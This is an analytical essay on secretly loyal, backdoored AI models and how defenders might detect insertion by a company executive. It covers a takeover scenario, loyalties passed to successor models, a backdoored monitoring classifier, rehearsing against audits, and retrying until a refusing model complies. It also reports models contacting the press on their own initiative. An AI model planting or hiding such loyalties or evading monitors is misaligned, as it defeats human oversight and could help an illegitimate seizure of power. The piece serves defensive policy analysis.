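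How much the monitor can see also depends on the type of loyalty. A model that decides when to act has to consider who would benefit and whether anyone would notice, and if the task is complicated, it may need to write some of this down. A model that responds to a password with one fixed action has nothing to work out, so its reasoning may look normal until it acts. The flexible loyalties that most worry writers on coups may therefore be easier to detect with this kind of monitoring than the simple ones researchers have built, as long as models reason in writing.

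Experiments on planted biases suggest that a monitor's success will be hard to predict. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measured how visible clinical biases were in models' written reasoning and internal activity. Racial bias tended to be more visible in both when the model was more accurate at its clinical task. Gender bias tended to be less visible in internal activity when the model had kept more of the original model's conversational quality. The second result is worrying for an auditor because plotters would want a model that still talked normally.

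Activations are closer to an EEG recording, and are similarly hard to interpret. A developer could compare them with the model's written reasoning. If a probe repeatedly responded to a particular minister while the model was drafting advice, but the written reasoning never mentioned him, investigators could look at those conversations first. Many such mismatches would be harmless, because models do not write down everything that affects an answer. Investigators could rerun the conversations with another minister's name and see whether the advice changed.

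## An executive with an automated workforce: the traces of insertion

Comparing a model with its earlier versions cannot expose a loyalty they all share. Investigators then have to look for evidence of the planting itself, such as the order to do it, the data added or the permissions used. This evidence is inside the company, where a senior plotter may be able to alter it. Davidson and colleagues consider an executive at a leading AI company the most likely principal of a secretly loyal model, and in their scenario he needs hardly any human help.

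### Project Prometheus

The story is set in 2030, when the US government has merged the country's leading AI work into one project under a fictional director, Nathan Reeves. Once the project's AI can improve itself, he gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear what the Pentagon will do with the technology, and an AI adviser that only he can use suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. He gives the order, and each generation passes the loyalty to the next. Outside testers find nothing because the project is so far ahead of them. The armed forces adopt drones, tanks and communication networks with the same loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

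Reeves's AI workforce obeys him openly before it builds anything secretly loyal. Unlike Nasser and Chávez, he therefore never has to sound anyone out.

AI systems cannot yet do research without people, though they seem to do much more of it than a year ago, judging by the laboratories' own figures. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged that May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours.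 OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

The table divides the scenario into steps.

| Step | People who must take part | Traces | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executive obtains AI researchers that obey him without the usual checks | The executive and whoever grants the access | Permissions, access logs | The company's security staff |
| He tells them to make the next model loyal | The executive | His messages | The company |
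| They prepare the data and train the model | Nobody, once research is fully automated | Data versions, code changes, use of computing power, the AI researchers' written reasoning | The company, and perhaps a cloud provider for the computing |
| The model passes its safety tests | Testers, unless AI systems have replaced them | Test results, stored weights | The company and any outside assessors |
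| The model gives its successors the same loyalty | Nobody | The same as for the first training | The company, through systems that may now be loyal to him |
| A ministry or army adopts a model | Officials outside the company | Contracts, acceptance tests | The government |

An executive who tried to plant a secret loyalty in an AI in 2026 would still need people to carry out the training. Full automation would remove that need, but he would still have to give the order at least once.

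### Passing the loyalty on

Davidson and colleagues expect the first planting to be the hardest, because models without the loyalty might notice the attempt and oppose it. Once loyal systems do the development work, they help with every later planting, and only people who still oversee that work are likely to catch them. A company that tests each model just before release could miss this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a model's attempt to poison its successor as an example of a risk that arises earlier, during internal use.

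The loyalty also has to survive every handover. If each handover preserves it with probability q, it reaches the nth successor with probability qⁿ. With q at 90 per cent, that is 59 per cent for the fifth successor and 35 per cent for the tenth. Each generation also gives defenders another chance to find the loyalty. If every audit had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding it, five audits would find it 67 per cent of the time. But audits that share a blind spot fail together, and after the first generation a secretly loyal system may be helping to run them.

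Researchers are some way from building anything like this. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether current methods can produce a model that judges for itself when and how to serve its principal. Banerjee expects plotters to wait until AI systems can train their successors, partly because an individual researcher would probably find the work too hard without a lot of help from AI.

### The order as evidence

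If automated AI researchers do the work, the plotter has to tell them what he wants. Banerjee regards this as a major advantage for defenders. The instruction has to be specific enough to act on and in something close to ordinary language, and a person probably can't disguise it easily. Defenders might struggle to follow what a highly capable AI researcher is doing, but they can read what a person has asked it to do.

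Unlike most of the ByLock records, such a message would show what its sender intended. The plot also could not proceed without it.

Traces of insertion are easier to find if few people are allowed to direct the training of new models, because reviewers have fewer false alarms to read. As an invented example, suppose that 5,000 employees each send 200 messages a day to AI systems, and that a monitor wrongly flags one message in 10,000. Reviewers would have to read 100 innocent messages every day. If only 50 employees may direct work on the next model, the monitor would flag about one innocent message a day from that group.

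Banerjee's argument is weaker if no single message reveals the plan. Davidson and colleagues warn that some misuse looks like legitimate work in any one session and becomes apparent only across many. They recommend that companies store the conversations and review them later alongside each user's role and duties. The role matters because safety researchers sometimes have good reason to ask for a disloyal model, so a reviewer who finds such a request needs to know whether it belongs to an approved experiment.

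The monitor can also fail. Kwon and colleagues cite work by Bowers and colleagues (2026), who used 32 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in a classifier, a program that screens a model's conversations. The classifier remained robust enough that adversarial testing could have missed the damage. An executive may not need to tamper with the monitor, since he could demand unmonitored access by arguing that it makes him more productive or reduces the company's legal exposure. But somebody would have to grant that exemption and would know about it. A company could require its board to approve any exemption and tell outside assessors about it.

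### Records in place of a membership list

Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the training data, the code used to generate it and train the model, and the history of changes to that code. They also suggest logging activity on researchers' computers and the written reasoning of any AI systems that help develop the model. With these records, an investigator who found a suspicious batch of examples could trace when it appeared, which account added it and who approved the change.

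Companies can arrange the work so that a plot leaves more of this evidence. In one of the paper's examples, one team writes the document that describes how a model should behave, a second writes general code for turning such documents into training examples, a third produces the examples for a particular model, and a fourth does the training. Someone confined to one team would find it much harder to plant a loyalty than someone who could influence all four. Several people should also review every piece of code. Davidson and colleagues concede that two of them might conspire, but the plotter would then have an accomplice who could inform on him.

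They also recommend taking a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. Changing even one weight would almost certainly produce a different string. If several people keep copies of the fingerprint, they can check later that nobody has altered the model. The check can't detect a loyalty planted during training, because the weights already contained it when the fingerprint was taken. Fingerprints of the training data would be more useful for that. An executive could still delete a poisoned file, but he could not replace it with a clean one without somebody noticing the mismatch.

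In Tehran in 1953, somebody apparently removed the proof against suspected officers from the army's files. An executive who controls the records could do the same. In the AXRP interview, Davidson said that in practice AI companies have few effective checks on their chief executives. Security therefore has to work against the most senior people, so at least one copy of the important logs should be somewhere they can't reach.

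Companies also have an ordinary commercial reason to keep fewer logs, since a court may later demand them as evidence. The court's power to demand them helps defenders. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The reported allegations concern safety failures, not secret loyalties, but such a case could expose internal records that a company would not show in a voluntary assessment.

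### Employees who talk

Davidson thinks a laboratory could not simply tell its staff about a coup and ask them to keep quiet, because they have friends and lives outside the company and would talk about something so remarkable. This protection shrinks as AI systems replace staff. If each of 100 researchers has an independent 2 per cent chance of noticing a planted loyalty and reporting it, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. With five researchers left, the chance is about 10 per cent.

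Employees also have to believe they can report safely. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, a researcher with doubts about an executive would probably hesitate longer after seeing colleagues lose their jobs.

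California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects some of these employees. Developers of the most advanced models may not retaliate against staff who assess or manage serious safety risks for reporting certain dangers to the authorities or to managers. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, though a report is not shared with any officer or director accused in it.

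An employee in Reeves's project would need that exception, but the law fits secret loyalties poorly in other respects. It defines a catastrophic risk largely as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. An employee who discovered that a model was slanting its advice to a ministry might struggle to show that this qualified. The law also might not protect someone outside the safety teams who noticed odd training data.

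### AI researchers that refuse

An executive who uses AI researchers still has to get them to comply. Davidson and colleagues describe how a company could make this easy without anyone plotting it, by training its AI engineers to follow all legal instructions. Some staff want ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would harm productivity. The AI engineers would then plant a secret loyalty if an executive asked, because doing so may be unethical but legal. The paper therefore proposes a separate rule that AI systems must refuse to help anyone plant secret loyalties or bypass a company's security.

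A Tudeh recruiter who was refused could try another officer, but an executive gains nothing by trying another copy of a model that reliably refuses. If the model refuses only most of the time, he can keep asking until it complies. With a model that complies one time in a hundred, he has a 95 per cent chance of success within 300 attempts. But he would have sent hundreds of incriminating messages, whereas the officers who turned down a recruiter left nothing in writing.

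He could also use a version without the safeguards. Companies train such versions for research, so Davidson and colleagues suggest making them available only through systems that record their use, or requiring several people to approve access. Companies could also train them only for particular tests and delete them afterwards.

The same paper recommends "AI whistleblowing", in which a company sets up its AI systems to alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. The evidence that models would do this is mixed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes artificial tests in which the model, told to take initiative and given the means, sometimes emailed the press or law enforcement about serious wrongdoing by its users. But none of the agents that objected to the attack on Hugging Face told a human. A model that contacts strangers on its own judgement could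 also do a lot of harm when it is mistaken.

A plotter could first try to train this habit out of his AI researchers. He would have to order another system or a member of staff to do it, and each order would be another chance for refusal or discovery. Employment law does not protect the AI. California's Act covers employees, and an executive who learns that a model has reported him can switch it off.

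### Rehearsing the attack

Banerjee argues that defenders who are at least as capable as the plotters and have as much computing power may be able to repeat the plotters' procedure, learn what a tampered model looks like and search for the same signs elsewhere. Banerjee describes this as a weak claim that a method of planting a loyalty might come with a method of finding it. There is no reason to expect the same for a hidden goal that arises by accident.

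An executive can ask what the auditors will look for, whereas an outside attacker may have to guess. He could test his model against the company's own audit methods and keep changing it until it passed. Auditors can remove part of this advantage by developing some of their methods outside the company and not revealing them before using them. The executive's repeated attempts would also use computing power and leave discarded versions of the model, so a company required to account for large uses of computing would have more to explain.

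Reeves's position is even stronger because nobody outside the project has comparable AI to rehearse with. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to share their best AI research systems with ordinary employees and auditors as well as executives.

### Checking one laboratory's model with another's

Banerjee also expects secret loyalties to be unrelated across companies, so a government could use models from several companies to check one another. Davidson makes a similar proposal for two companies that train their systems separately. Their models could audit each other for secret loyalties, and the armed forces could use both. For example, one company's system might control a robot while the other's could shut it down.

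A plotter with an independent 10 per cent chance of compromising each of three laboratories would compromise all three about once in a thousand attempts. Independence is most plausible when the plotter is a chief executive, who controls one company. A hostile government might have agents in several, and Davidson and colleagues think major adversaries will likely have some insiders in each other's leading AI projects. Poisoned text on the public internet could also end up in several companies' training data. Even separate suppliers of military equipment would share a weakness if they had all used the same company's AI to design their equipment.

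Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not get far ahead of the others, which would undermine this check. Even then, a weaker model could read the executive's messages and search training data for passages that favour somebody, since both can be in plain language. Companies will be reluctant to let a competitor's model see such material. One answer might be to run the competitor's model on the company's premises and have a neutral evaluator pass on only the conclusions.

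### Whether discovery deters

Discovering a plot once could end it permanently. Banerjee points out that a company that catches the culprit can dismiss him, support his prosecution and keep him out of the industry, and then train a clean model with more confidence. An accidental fault, by contrast, can recur in the next training run even after the company removes it from one model.

The prospect of being caught may also stop people from trying. If G is what a plotter expects to gain, L is what he would lose and p is the chance of being caught before he succeeds, the attempt looks worthwhile to him unless

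p × L > (1 − p) × G, or p > G / (G + L).

When the gain and the loss are equal, a 50 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter the executive. When he values the gain at nine times the loss, the chance has to exceed 90 per cent. Someone who hopes to rule a country may well value the gain that highly. He will also discount the risk of being discovered after he takes power, since nobody will then be able to punish him.

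Davidson and colleagues suggest that many leaders would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity appeared. If so, even safeguards that a determined person could remove would prevent many attempts. A plotter also risks handing power to AI systems that he believes are loyal but that have some other goal because their training went wrong. According to the April 2026 essay on secret loyalties, this risk probably would not deter many attackers, because some might accept a 90 per cent chance of losing control in return for a 10 per cent chance of a loyal superintelligence.

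States are harder to deter, as Banerjee acknowledges. A foreign intelligence service can replace an agent who has been caught, it may still have access to the company's network, and no court can easily punish it. An executive poses a different problem. The people who would normally investigate and dismiss a culprit work for him, so only a board, a court or a government could do it.

Investigators must also identify who planted the loyalty. An ambitious subordinate might have made the model loyal to the chief executive, or an enemy might have done so to get him blamed. Examining the model cannot establish who was responsible, so investigators would again depend on the messages, access logs and data versions.

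### Who can look from outside

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that these steps are voluntary and that evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on.

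Anthropic acted first. In mid-October, it began giving a team from METR employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted considerable control over what evaluators published.

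These terms would help a search for a secret loyalty, though METR is barred from using customer data and so cannot check whether the model treats one person differently in real use. Anthropic's other arrangements are weaker. It is paying the consultancy Accenture to act as an evaluator, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

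OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, they may see stored versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, which include much of what Davidson and colleagues ask for. Each assessor covers only part of the ground:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether training encourages models to subvert their developers, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens during internal use and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
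- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful behaviour, and will separately test the company's monitors.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the insides of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

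Apollo Research's work comes closest to a search for planted loyalties. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines scheming as models covertly subverting their developers "in pursuit of unintended goals", but a chief executive who ordered a loyalty would intend it. The same training data and records could still expose the loyalty if OpenAI shows Apollo the relevant ones. METR could also miss a loyalty planted outside the run it is examining.

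The rules on contact with staff would make it harder for an informer to reach the assessors. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

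Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. His criticism holds for a plot by an executive, because an employee could report one only with the company's knowledge.

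Time is another limit. After the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that reports from his team's AI agents were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI. Four months is a great improvement, but those investigators knew which incident they were studying, whereas someone searching for a secret loyalty may not know whether there is anything to find.

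Few laws would compel a company to open its records. California's Act makes large developers describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate the most capable general-purpose models itself and request access, which can include source code. An executive can't end that power by cancelling a contract, as he might with a voluntary assessor, but the Commission would still depend on the company having kept an honest record of how it trained the model.
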